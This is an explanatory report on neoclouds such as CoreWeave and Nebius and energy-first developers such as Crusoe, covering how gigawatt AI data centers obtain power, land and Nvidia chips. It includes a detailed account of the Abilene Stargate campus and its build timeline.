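# Neoclouds and energy-first developers as new entrants to gigawatt AI compute

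## What are neoclouds and energy-first developers?

Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which customers use to train and run AI models. The largest is CoreWeave, based in New Jersey. Another is Nebius, based in Amsterdam. Energy-first developers start with a source of electric power and build AI data centers around it. Crusoe, founded in Denver, is the leading example, and it also runs its own neocloud. Both kinds of company work alongside the much bigger hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which are the largest operators of data centers.

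The neocloud industry is young. *Neoclouds*, from the research publisher measuredai, puts the industry's combined revenue at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* shows revenue of $229 million in 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2025, with a net loss in both years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

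### A gigawatt of AI compute

The industry measures AI data centers in electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Electricity usually reaches the site at high voltage through a substation, then transformers and switchgear lower the voltage and distribute the power among racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers. Most of the computing happens in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs that neoclouds rent out. Builders pack GPUs tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. NVIDIA's standard rack holds 72 of them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI.

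A rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 20 kilowatts for a rack in a conventional data center, according to *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026). Air cannot remove the heat this produces from so small a space, so operators pipe liquid coolant to the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that a site at full load draws about 1.4 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses, with the extra 0.4 watts going to cooling and electrical losses. Networking and other equipment adds 14% to what the servers need. A gigawatt at the substation therefore leaves some 630 MW for the racks, enough for about 4,400 GB300 racks, or 320,000 GPUs. Loizeau puts the ratio of total power to computing power lower for liquid-cooled sites, at 1.1 to 1.2, which would allow 370,000 to 400,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* equates 4.25 GW,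 planned for an OpenAI site, with about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. This falls between the other two estimates and is a reasonable round number for this generation.

The number of GPUs per gigawatt was higher for older chips. CoreWeave told the US Senate that in December 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs running on 360 megawatts, or nearly 700,000 per gigawatt. Loizeau expects NVIDIA's next racks to draw 220 kilowatts each. If they also hold 72 GPUs, the number per gigawatt would drop to between 200,000 and 260,000. Fewer chips per gigawatt does not mean less computing, because each new chip does more work than the one before.

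Some companies also report all the power a site will draw, while others report only the power for computing equipment. The Helios campus in Texas, CoreWeave's largest planned site, will draw 800 MW in total, of which 526 MW is for computing equipment. A reader who compares one company's site power with another's equipment power can be wrong by about half.

Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and buildings. In an Epoch AI model, owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years.

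### The layers of the business

Few of these companies own every layer of the business, from the substation to the software. The first layer is land and power, meaning a site with a grid connection or its own generators. The second is a powered shell, a building with power and cooling but without the customer's computers. The third is the chips and the network that connects them. The fourth is cloud software, which lets customers use the machines. It assigns jobs to chips, keeps customers' data separate and identifies failing machines before they stall a training run that may occupy thousands of GPUs. The last layer is the model developer, who trains or runs AI models on these machines.

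At one site in Ward County, Texas, different companies own the land, install the GPUs and use them. Ionic Digital, which emerged from Celsius Mining's bankruptcy, owns the land and the power connection and mined bitcoin there until late 2025. The neocloud Nscale has leased the site for ten and a half years, is paying to fit it out and plans to install about 104,000 GB300 GPUs. Microsoft has signed up to use them, with deliveries planned in phases from the third quarter of 2026. measuredai notes that Microsoft may take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent.

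Revenue per megawatt depends on what a company sells. CoreWeave takes in roughly $10 to $12 million a year for each megawatt it has running, while Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that houses CoreWeave's machines, takes in about $1.4 million, according to *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026). But CoreWeave, unlike Core Scientific, has to buy the chips and bears the loss when newer ones make them less valuable. Bajarin therefore argues against treating the group as one kind of business, and separates full cloud companies (CoreWeave, Nebius) from "bare-metal" companies that rent out machines with little software (IREN) and from landlords that sell power and space.

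The table draws on measuredai and Bajarin and describes the companies as they stood in mid-2026.

| Company | Land and power | Buildings | Chips | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Leases | Leases almost all of its 49 data centers; first self-built one due late 2026 | Owns | Computing with its own full cloud software |
| Nebius | Leases at its main running sites; owns sites in Missouri, Pennsylvania and Alabama | Leases its largest, in New Jersey; building its own, with first power in Missouri and Pennsylvania planned for October 2027 | Owns | Computing with its own full cloud software |
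| Crusoe | Develops sites and on-site generation; partners or the grid supply part of the power | Builds for large customers; sold most of its share in its first Abilene, Texas, campus | Oracle supplies them at Abilene; Crusoe runs others in its own cloud | Finished data centers, and a cloud service |
| Nscale | Owns a campus in West Virginia; leases in Texas and North Carolina | Same split | Owns | Dedicated clusters, mainly for Microsoft |
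| Lambda | Leases | Leases space in other companies' data centers | Owns | GPU cloud service and hardware |
| Fluidstack | Leases | Leases at five US sites; bought out its partner in the building at one of them in July 2026 | Operates them; other companies own some | Clusters run for Anthropic and other developers |
| IREN | Owns | Owns | Owns | Machines with little added software |

Most of the owned data centers in the table are not yet operating. measuredai found that nearly every neocloud data center then in operation was in rented space, and that the gigawatt-scale campuses neoclouds own would first get power in 2027 or later.

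### Where the three main companies came from

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). Its founders, three commodities traders, used NVIDIA GPUs to verify transactions on the Ethereum network, which paid them in its own currency. They then built a cloud service using the GPUs. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, told Goldman (2024), in *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion*, that they had known the chips could have other uses but had no idea what the AI market would become.

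Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 to use natural gas that oil producers were burning off because no pipeline could take it away. The company burned the gas in generators to power small, movable data centers beside the wells. Crusoe sold this business, including its bitcoin mining, to the firm NYDIG in June 2025 and turned entirely to AI, but it still starts with the power supply. By mid-2026 it had procured 155 gas turbines and generator sets, with a combined rating of about 3.8 GW, for projects at various stages.

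Nebius is what remained of Yandex, the Russian internet company, after Yandex sold its Russian businesses in May 2024. It resumed trading on Nasdaq that year and put its large cash holdings into AI infrastructure. In November 2024 it leased about 5 MW in Kansas City. Less than two years later it was planning two campuses of its own, in Missouri and Pennsylvania, of up to 1.2 GW each.

Other companies in the industry also came from mining. Nscale grew out of the bitcoin miner Arkon Energy, and IREN and most of the landlords were miners too. Lambda, which began in 2012, is an exception. It spent a decade selling GPU hardware and cloud time to researchers.

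### Why a market opened after 2022

Demand for GPUs jumped at the end of 2022, when generative AI took off, and the established clouds could not meet it. Even Microsoft reportedly signed with CoreWeave in 2023 to get more GPUs for OpenAI. NVIDIA also had reasons to supply new clouds, since Amazon and other big customers were developing competing chips. It invested in CoreWeave in 2023 and, according to Goldman, allotted it a generous number of GPUs, though Intrator denied that CoreWeave went ahead of Amazon in the queue.

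Neoclouds also sold a different product from ordinary clouds, which rent out machines by the hour to many customers whose needs rise and fall. AI developers wanted thousands of linked GPUs, reserved for years and ready on a fixed date, and neoclouds were willing to give a whole site to one customer.

Daniel Newman, an analyst at Futurum Research, doubted in 2024 that the neocloud business would outlast the chip shortage, and thought Microsoft was only covering a short-term gap. Demand has not faded so far. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. The rent for an NVIDIA H100, which first shipped in 2022, rose about 36% between May 2025 and May 2026, to roughly $2.65 an hour on one-year terms.

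Part of the reason is that power is now scarce as well as chips. Bajarin writes that switchgear can take a year to obtain, transformers more than two years, and a high-voltage substation often three to five. Spending more does not shorten these waits much. A hyperscaler may therefore want to rent from a company that already has a site with a power connection, such as an old bitcoin mine, even if it could afford to build its own.

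AI training also gives builders more freedom in where and how they build. A training run does not need to be near its users, so neoclouds can build where energy is cheap. It can also restart from a saved checkpoint after a power failure, so they can leave out much of the backup equipment. Loizeau estimates that these choices, along with denser racks and factory-made parts, roughly halve the capital cost per megawatt compared with a conventional cloud facility and cut construction time from 24 months or more to about 12. Loizeau also warns that neoclouds are betting on demand for training and other uses that tolerate interruptions. Owners may have to refit some of these buildings if customers start to want fast answers at any time.

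### Contracted power, active power and take-or-pay

A neocloud's size can be measured by its active power, which is the capacity switched on and available to serve customers, or by its contracted power, which is all the capacity it has signed for, whether or not it is running. The two can differ widely. CoreWeave had over 850 MW active and about 3.1 GW contracted at the end of 2025, and more than 1 GW active and over 3.5 GW contracted by the end of March 2026. Plans are less firm than contracts. CoreWeave aims for more than 8 GW active by 2030, and Crusoe, which had 4.9 GW contracted in mid-2026, put its "pipeline" of possible projects above 40 GW.

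Most of CoreWeave's customers sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025, its contracts averaged about five years. These contracts also help the company borrow. Its backlog, the revenue customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned, grew from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave states that earning this revenue depends on delivering the capacity and keeping it available, so a late building can delay revenue even when the customer is willing to pay.

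### Independent developers, or more reach for the leaders?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at the leading edge of capability. It is independent if it decides what to train and does not rely on a rival developer or a single hyperscaler for compute or money. A small company that rents a few hundred chips for a specialized model is not a frontier developer, even if it is independent. Google DeepMind trains frontier models, but it is not independent because its compute and money come from Google.

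A lab can rent its compute and still qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use, as Epoch AI points out. The test is whether the lab could stay at the frontier if one supplier or backer withdrew, and applying it requires checking who backs and supplies the company named in the rental contract. Anthropic, for instance, uses clusters that Fluidstack runs. Google guarantees the rent on Fluidstack's sites, supplies chips for some of them, owns about 14% of Anthropic and trains rival models. But Anthropic also gets a large part of its compute from Amazon, so it is unclear whether it passes the test.

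Neoclouds and energy-first developers may increase the number of independent frontier AI developers, or they may mainly extend the reach of a few well-funded labs and hyperscalers. They could add independent developers because a company that could never build a large data center can now rent one. In July 2026, Nebius signed an agreement worth more than $1 billion to supply Reflection AI, a young model developer. CoreWeave's customer base has also widened, at least as measured by its backlog. Its largest customer accounted for 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025, but no customer accounted for more than 35% by the end of the year.

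Those who favor the second answer look at who pays now. Microsoft is an anchor customer of five of the six neoclouds that measuredai profiled, and Google guarantees the rent of the sixth, Fluidstack. Microsoft rents out some of this capacity to its own customers. Bajarin describes neoclouds as increasingly an outside channel for hyperscalers to get power and compute. CoreWeave's backlog is now spread more widely, but that can also be read this way. OpenAI and Meta have committed about $22 billion and $21 billion to the company, and contracts of that size reduce Microsoft's share without adding any new labs.

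## How does an energy-first developer secure a gigawatt of power?

An energy-first developer starts the slow work on land and power before it has a customer, or while the buildings are under construction. In November 2026, Google bought a site in southeast Wyoming where Crusoe had not yet started construction. Crusoe had already chosen the land, obtained government approvals and planned a power supply with its partner, Tallgrass Energy.

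Crusoe's best-known project is in Abilene, West Texas. In June 2024, Crusoe began work there on what became an eight-building data center campus with a planned total of 1.2 GW. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a program in which OpenAI, Oracle, the investor SoftBank and others are building very large data centers.

### From empty land to running machines

Developers start their search for a site with power. A gigawatt campus needs several hundred acres near a high-voltage transmission line or a large gas pipeline, preferably both. Abilene was attractive because it was near surplus wind power, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing sites. The Abilene campus covers 1,100 acres. Two later Stargate sites cover 700 acres in Shackelford County, Texas, and 1,400 acres in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025).

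A specialist gains time at this stage by working on many sites before knowing who will use them. By November 2026, Crusoe had more than 6 GW contracted and a pipeline of possible projects several times larger. Many of those projects may never find a customer. In June, Crusoe paused the Wyoming project after failing to win customers, including Google, as Collins reported in *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (2026).

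The developer then needs control of the land, which it can buy or lease. At Abilene the land belongs to Lancium, which prepares campuses for large users of electricity. Lancium acquires land, arranges the grid connection and does the site engineering, according to Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*. Crusoe constructs the buildings, and the two companies plan to divide the work the same way on a gigawatt campus in Childress, Texas, which the Russian outlet ServerNews covered in *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026). This arrangement leaves Crusoe with less to do, since much of the power work is already under way when it gets the land.

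At the same time, the developer seeks local approvals for land use, emissions from any generators and often a tax arrangement. Doña Ana County's commissioners approved an industrial revenue bond for the project in September 2025.

The grid connection usually takes longest. The developer applies to the local utility, the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, and then a substation has to be built. Bajarin estimates that a high-voltage substation takes three to five years, longer than Crusoe has needed to put up the buildings at Abilene. But Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. Developers first planned the site for cryptocurrency mining, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI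 didn't want*. A second substation, of 1 GW, was unfinished in September 2025, looked close to completion in January 2026 and looked complete in July.

A developer that cannot wait for the grid can install generators on site and use their electricity without passing it through the public grid, an arrangement called behind-the-meter power. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines from GE Vernova and began clearing ground for a power plant in December 2024, then applied for an air permit the following month. The 360 MW plant was complete in January 2026, 13 months after clearing began.

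Crusoe committed money to turbines before it had permission to run them at Abilene. In June 2025 it ordered 19 more of the same model without announcing where they would go. A developer with several projects can take that risk more easily than one with a single site, because it can send the turbines to whichever project is ready. Hyperscalers also have many sites and far more money, so a specialist gains an advantage from ordering early only if it is willing to commit sooner than they are.

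Construction overlaps with securing power. According to Lockwood's notes, which draw on press reports, the shell of Abilene's first building cost $292 million and was built between June 2024 and May 2025, and interior work continued until September. Oracle began delivering racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in June 2025. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install about 50,000 of the chips. The second building started about three months after the first and followed a similar course.

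A building is energized when electricity reaches it, but customers can use it only after technicians have installed and tested the racks, the network and the cooling. Crusoe says it built and energized the first two Abilene buildings in under a year. That is hard to compare with Epoch AI's dates for full operation, September 2025 for the first building and December for the second. By Epoch AI's dates, the two buildings took almost 19 months from the first land clearing to full operation.

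### Grid, gas, fuel cells and batteries

Most developers that bring their own power have chosen gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of gas generation planned for data centers' own supply, and estimated that renewables would provide less than 20% of the energy from behind-the-meter projects by 2032. The proposed capacity is many times larger than what is now running, but it shows that behind-the-meter power has spread beyond a few specialists.

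Gas generators vary widely in size. Crusoe's 29 GE Vernova turbines are rated at nearly 1 GW in total, or about 34 MW each. They are aeroderivative, meaning they are based on jet engines, and they arrive largely assembled. The Abilene plant is "simple cycle", meaning it doesn't use the turbines' hot exhaust to make more electricity. It is simple and quick to build, but it burns more gas per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant, which does use the exhaust. At the Shackelford County site, the developers Vantage and VoltaGrid plan to use piston engines instead of turbines.

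On a site without a grid connection, small units also limit how much power is lost when one fails. If one 34 MW turbine out of 30 fails, the site loses about 3% of its supply and a few spare units can cover the loss, whereas a site that loses one very large turbine may lose hundreds of megawatts at once.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. They come in modules and pollute the local air less than turbines, but they usually cost more to buy. Crusoe and Tallgrass planned to combine fuel cells with gas turbines and grid power in Wyoming, and eventually to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground.

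Batteries don't generate power, but they respond faster than any turbine. They can cover the seconds or minutes after a generator fails and absorb the sudden swings in demand when thousands of GPUs pause or restart together. In March 2026 Crusoe agreed with Form Energy on 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries, which are designed to discharge over days. That is enough energy to run a 1 GW site for 12 hours, but these batteries would supply a smaller load for longer.

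| Source | Speed | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Often three to five years for a new high-voltage substation | Usually the cheapest over a long period | The utility may have no spare capacity |
| Small gas turbines | 13 months for 360 MW at Abilene | High fuel use | Air permits, a gas supply and spare units |
| Large gas turbines | Slower to build | Lower fuel use in a combined-cycle plant | One failure removes a large block of power |
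| Fuel cells | Quick to add in modules once delivered | High purchase price | Most still need a gas supply |
| Batteries | Under eight months at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis | An addition to the cost of generation | They store electricity and cannot replace a generator |

Developers accept expensive electricity because delay costs more. If on-site gas power costs three cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, a gigawatt running all year, which uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, would cost about $260 million extra. CoreWeave earns $10 to $12 million a year per running megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt of rented chips would bring in $10 to $12 billion a year, and the extra power cost would equal eight or nine days of revenue. A company that rents out only space and power earns about $1.4 million per megawatt, so the same sum would take nearly a fifth of its income if it, rather than its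 tenant, paid the electricity bill.

Developers also need capital for the generators. In October 2026, Crusoe arranged a $700 million financing facility for power equipment alone. Generating power off the grid does not guarantee an early start either. The New Mexico campus plans to run on its own gas power, but Oracle gave its developer formal notice over energy delays in September 2026, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026).

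A common compromise is to run the site on its own gas generators until the substation is ready, then connect to the grid and keep the generators for power cuts. This suits AI training in particular, since training tolerates interruptions. The developer doesn't have to wait for the grid or, once connected, burn expensive gas all year. But it has to pay for two power supplies, one of which will be idle most of the time.

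### Crusoe's gas venture

Crusoe has also tried to secure turbines through partners. In March 2025 it announced a joint venture with Engine No. 1, a San Francisco investment firm, to provide 4.5 GW of gas power for data centers. Data Center Frontier reported that the venture would use seven GE Vernova turbines that Engine No. 1 and the oil company Chevron had acquired. That is about 640 MW per turbine, nearly 20 times the rating of the small turbines that Crusoe bought itself. Turbines that large are better suited to a permanent power station than to a temporary supply that must be running quickly.

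The venture gave Crusoe a claim on turbines it did not have to order itself, and gave its partners a buyer for power that did not depend on a utility. The partners also planned to add carbon capture. The 4.5 GW was planned supply and had little to do with the early progress at Abilene. Crusoe had ordered turbines and applied for the Abilene air permit before announcing the venture.

### Small data centers that go to the power

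Some spare power comes in amounts too small for a campus. A wind farm, a hydroelectric dam or a local grid may have a few megawatts to sell, and a new transmission line could cost more than the electricity is worth. Crusoe's original business put movable data centers beside oil wells for this reason, and its new modular data centers apply the idea to AI. Workers assemble the power, cooling and rack space in a factory, and trucks carry the finished units to the site. That leaves less to build there, and several sites can start at once.

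In September 2026 Crusoe opened a $200 million factory to mass-produce these units, according to The Business Index's *Crusoe Built OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Now It's Betting on Tiny Ones* (2026). The newsletter describes two intended markets: edge computing, which places machines close to users so answers arrive quickly, and sovereign computing, in which a government or national company wants the machines on its own territory. Investors appear to like the plan. TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026) reported a funding round that month that valued Crusoe at about $30.9 billion.

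For training a frontier model, modular units are a weak substitute for a gigawatt campus. Reaching a gigawatt would take 200 sites of 5 MW each, and chips spread across them could not exchange data as quickly as chips in one building. The units suit companies that want to run finished models or train smaller ones. These companies may be independent, but most are not frontier developers.

### Abilene, from Lancium to OpenAI

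Lancium owns the Abilene campus. Crusoe built the data centers there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, a directory entry. Oracle also owns the chips.

Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle originally intended to lease the site from Crusoe and rent it to Microsoft, which would have supplied OpenAI. After OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, Microsoft appears to have dropped out, and Oracle supplied OpenAI directly. Crusoe's role hardly changed, because in both arrangements it was preparing buildings for a hyperscaler, with OpenAI as the eventual user.

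Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on a September 2026 earnings call that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had been trained at the site, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. An energy-first developer has therefore provided the buildings for at least one frontier training run. OpenAI was already among the best-funded labs in the world, and it got access to the site through Oracle.

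#### What the gas plant is for

The companies have mostly described Abilene's gas plant as backup. According to Oracle's September 2025 fact sheet, the campus draws mainly on ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, and the turbines will eventually replace diesel generators. Cleanview thinks the turbines may have first served as the main power supply for training, before the full grid connection was ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said when visiting in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." In 2026 Epoch AI described the supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power, including local wind.

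The construction dates suggest that gas mattered more as the campus grew. When the first building came into full use in September 2025, five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction, but the inherited 200 MW substation probably did more to get that building running. Epoch AI judged that the substation could power the first two buildings. That may be a little generous, since 1.2 GW spread over eight buildings is 150 MW each, or 300 MW for two, but the substation could have carried most of their load. Buildings 3 and 4 came into use around May 2026, after Crusoe had finished the gas plant and before satellite images showed the 1 GW substation complete, so gas could have supplied the extra power in the meantime.

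Abilene's final gas capacity is less clear. Cleanview infers that most or all of the 29 GE Vernova turbines could be going there, because all 29, together with 180 MW from another manufacturer, would provide about 1.18 GW, almost exactly the campus's planned size. But O'Brien still put the plant at 350 MW in March 2026, and Cleanview's account of what Crusoe has installed includes only five of the 29. The other 24 would supply about 830 MW, which is also close to what the neighboring extension needs.

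#### What is running now

On September 10, 2026, Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings to its customer, with 618 MW, or 75% of the campus's capacity. This is Oracle's most recent firm figure, and it matches Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW of computing equipment per building. With cooling and electrical losses, six buildings would draw about 900 MW at full load.

Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around the start of November, which would bring the total to 824 MW of computing equipment and the campus to its planned 1.2 GW. For that date, it assumed that building 8 would take as long as building 3 had taken from the same stage. But on November 20, Oracle described construction only as close to completion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The safest reading for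 early December is therefore that at least 618 MW is running and the remaining 206 MW is either in use or nearly ready.

#### The extension that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600 MW expansion near the campus. They dropped the plan in March 2026, and Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took up a project on the neighboring land.

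Crusoe (2026) described the new project as two buildings, each with 336 MW of computing equipment, and a dedicated 900 MW power plant, with batteries to help keep the supply steady. Crusoe had begun clearing the land by March 2026 and expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. The project would bring the Abilene site, including the original eight buildings, to about 2.1 GW.

The power plant has less spare capacity than its size suggests. The two buildings' computing equipment will need 672 MW. Loizeau gives a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.2 for liquid-cooled sites, so cooling and losses would raise the need to about 810 MW. That would leave about 90 MW, the output of two or three small turbines, to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

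Crusoe lost little time when it switched customers because it could offer the same site to another large buyer, which is an advantage of developing a site before securing a customer. The buyers that can afford a site like this are companies such as Microsoft and Google. When OpenAI withdrew, Microsoft, which still owned about 27% of OpenAI, took its place. Google bought the Wyoming site, and Crusoe is building another campus for Google in Armstrong County, Texas.

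### Is an energy-first developer faster?

Lochmiller has described Crusoe as building "at a velocity the industry has never seen". That claim can be tested against other companies' campuses, several of which Epoch AI tracks with the same method. It measures build time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. The power figures in the table cover only computing equipment.

| Campus | Builder and user | Visible start | First large block in use | Later progress |
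|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, for Oracle and OpenAI | May 2024 | 206 MW in December 2025, after 19 months | 618 MW in September 2026, after 27 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | February 2024 | Seven buildings in June 2025, after 16 months | 1,037 MW by November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI (now SpaceXAI), at first for itself | February 2025 | 239 MW in October 2025, after 8 months | 946 MW in June 2026, after 16 months |
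| Another hyperscaler campus in Epoch AI's records | A hyperscaler | October 2023 | 284 MW in June 2025, after 21 months | Still 284 MW in June 2026 |

Crusoe comes out ahead of only the last of these. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, seven buildings were operating about 16 months after land clearing, while Abilene had one operating at the same age. Amazon's buildings are smaller, but seven average ones would still draw about 500 MW, more than three times the site power of one Abilene building. This estimate is based on the plan for 30 buildings and 2.2 GW reported in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025).

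xAI, a lab that built for itself, is the clearest counterexample. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows it reaching 946 MW in less time than Crusoe needed to bring 103 MW into full use. xAI had a head start because it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet instead of constructing the first building. For power, it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and added a large set of batteries. It used the same behind-the-meter methods as an energy-first developer without hiring one. xAI had already built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

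These comparisons are uncertain. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. That range is too wide to rank campuses of similar size with confidence, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Colossus 2 and Abilene, which had an estimated 946 MW and 412 MW in June 2026. The dates are uncertain too. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. The choice of starting point can matter even more. DataCenterNews dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after Epoch AI's date for land clearing, and using the later date makes Amazon look even faster.

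Abilene's overall pace is ordinary among the largest projects. If its seventh building is running, the campus passed 1 GW of total site power about 29 months (2.4 years) after land clearing. Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the frontier campuses it examined, including projected dates.

But measuring build time from land clearing leaves out the earlier years, when a specialist may save a customer the most time. Abilene had a substation two years before Crusoe began building. Google could buy the Wyoming site with its approvals in place, and Microsoft could start on land beside a working campus. Lancium deserves much of the credit for Abilene's head start because it supplied the land and the grid connection.

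## How do these companies obtain AI chips, and how much do they depend on Nvidia?

A data center with power earns little until it has chips, and most neoclouds buy theirs from Nvidia. Nvidia also owns shares in several neoclouds, rents machines from some and guarantees part of the rent for others.

### From powered shell to working cluster

Neoclouds buy AI chips already assembled into racks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, and server makers such as Dell assemble the racks. A neocloud has to order the racks long before its building is ready and try to time their delivery to the building's completion. If either is late, most of the cost is lost income. Nscale's rent at Ward County is $65 a month per kilowatt, according to measuredai, or about $15 million a month for the 234 MW it first leased, while the 104,000 GPUs planned there would bring in about $200 million a month, even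 at the rental price of the older H100.

When the racks arrive, technicians connect them to power, cooling and two kinds of network. Copper links inside each rack join its 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Optical cables and switches connect the racks to one another. Technicians must flush the cooling pipes before use because debris can block the narrow channels that carry liquid over the chips.

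The operator then does a "burn-in", running the machines at full load, often for days, so that weak parts fail before the customer arrives. CoreWeave also runs automatic health checks, both passive, by monitoring readings from working machines, and active, by giving a machine a test job. It looks for faults such as "link flaps", where a network connection keeps dropping and returning, and silent data corruption, where a chip produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. Silent corruption is especially troublesome in training because it can spoil a model for some time before anyone notices.

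The customer then runs its own acceptance tests and usually starts paying once the machines pass. Large contracts do this in stages. Nebius is handing over the New Jersey capacity it is providing to Microsoft in nine blocks, and owes damages if it is late.

Repairs continue for as long as the cluster runs. In a large training run the GPUs work in step, so one failure can stop all of them until the software brings in a spare machine and restarts from the last checkpoint. At the H100 price of $2.65 an hour, a stalled run on 10,000 GPUs wastes $26,500 an hour. Such losses are hardest on young companies, several of which have spent more than 80% of their initial funding on GPUs, according to *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026).

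### What the ClusterMAX review found

In a review called ClusterMAX, the research firm SemiAnalysis rates how well neoclouds do this work. It tests the machines, asks customers about their experience and scores each provider on ten criteria. The November 2025 edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), covers 84 providers and draws on a survey of more than 140 customers. The SemiAnalysis *GPU Cloud Reviews* page for that edition lists one provider at Platinum (the top rating), five at Gold, 12 at Silver and 19 at Bronze (the lowest rating SemiAnalysis recommends). More than half of the providers fell below Bronze.

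CoreWeave held the only Platinum rating until September 2026, when Nebius joined it, as Scott (2026) reported in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*. The reviewers deliberately caused a fault in one of Nebius's Nvidia racks. Nebius's system immediately detected the fault and restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. Other providers' racks of the same type needed someone to step in. The reviewers found that CoreWeave's health checks worked and that nearly all tests reached the expected values without adjustment.

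One fault in one rack is a small sample, but it tests the right skill, because a cluster of thousands of racks will have failures constantly. The review is less informative about gigawatt sites because SemiAnalysis designed it for the average business customer. A frontier lab that rents a whole campus brings its own engineers and may want little of the neocloud's software. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, has a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the companies it covers.

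Patel thinks a neocloud has to manage everything from land and power to chip shipments, networking and cooling, and that one good only at sales will fail to deliver on its contracts. He says most data center builders who try to become clouds are bad at it.

### Who gets the chips

Nvidia does not publish how it divides scarce chips among its customers, but hyperscalers have the advantage of size. Amazon alone plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* (Peddie, 2026). Nvidia also reserves much of the supply chain in advance. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to late July 2026. They had reached $390 billion by late October, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). These commitments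 secure chips for Nvidia's customers but may leave less memory for companies that make competing chips.

Neoclouds have still received Nvidia's new chips early. CoreWeave was the first to offer each of Nvidia's last few generations, and in June 2026 it received the first rack of the newest, Vera Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter on the market. The first rack was a small share of that volume, but customers pay more for the newest chips, and a provider that has them a few months early can win a five-year contract.

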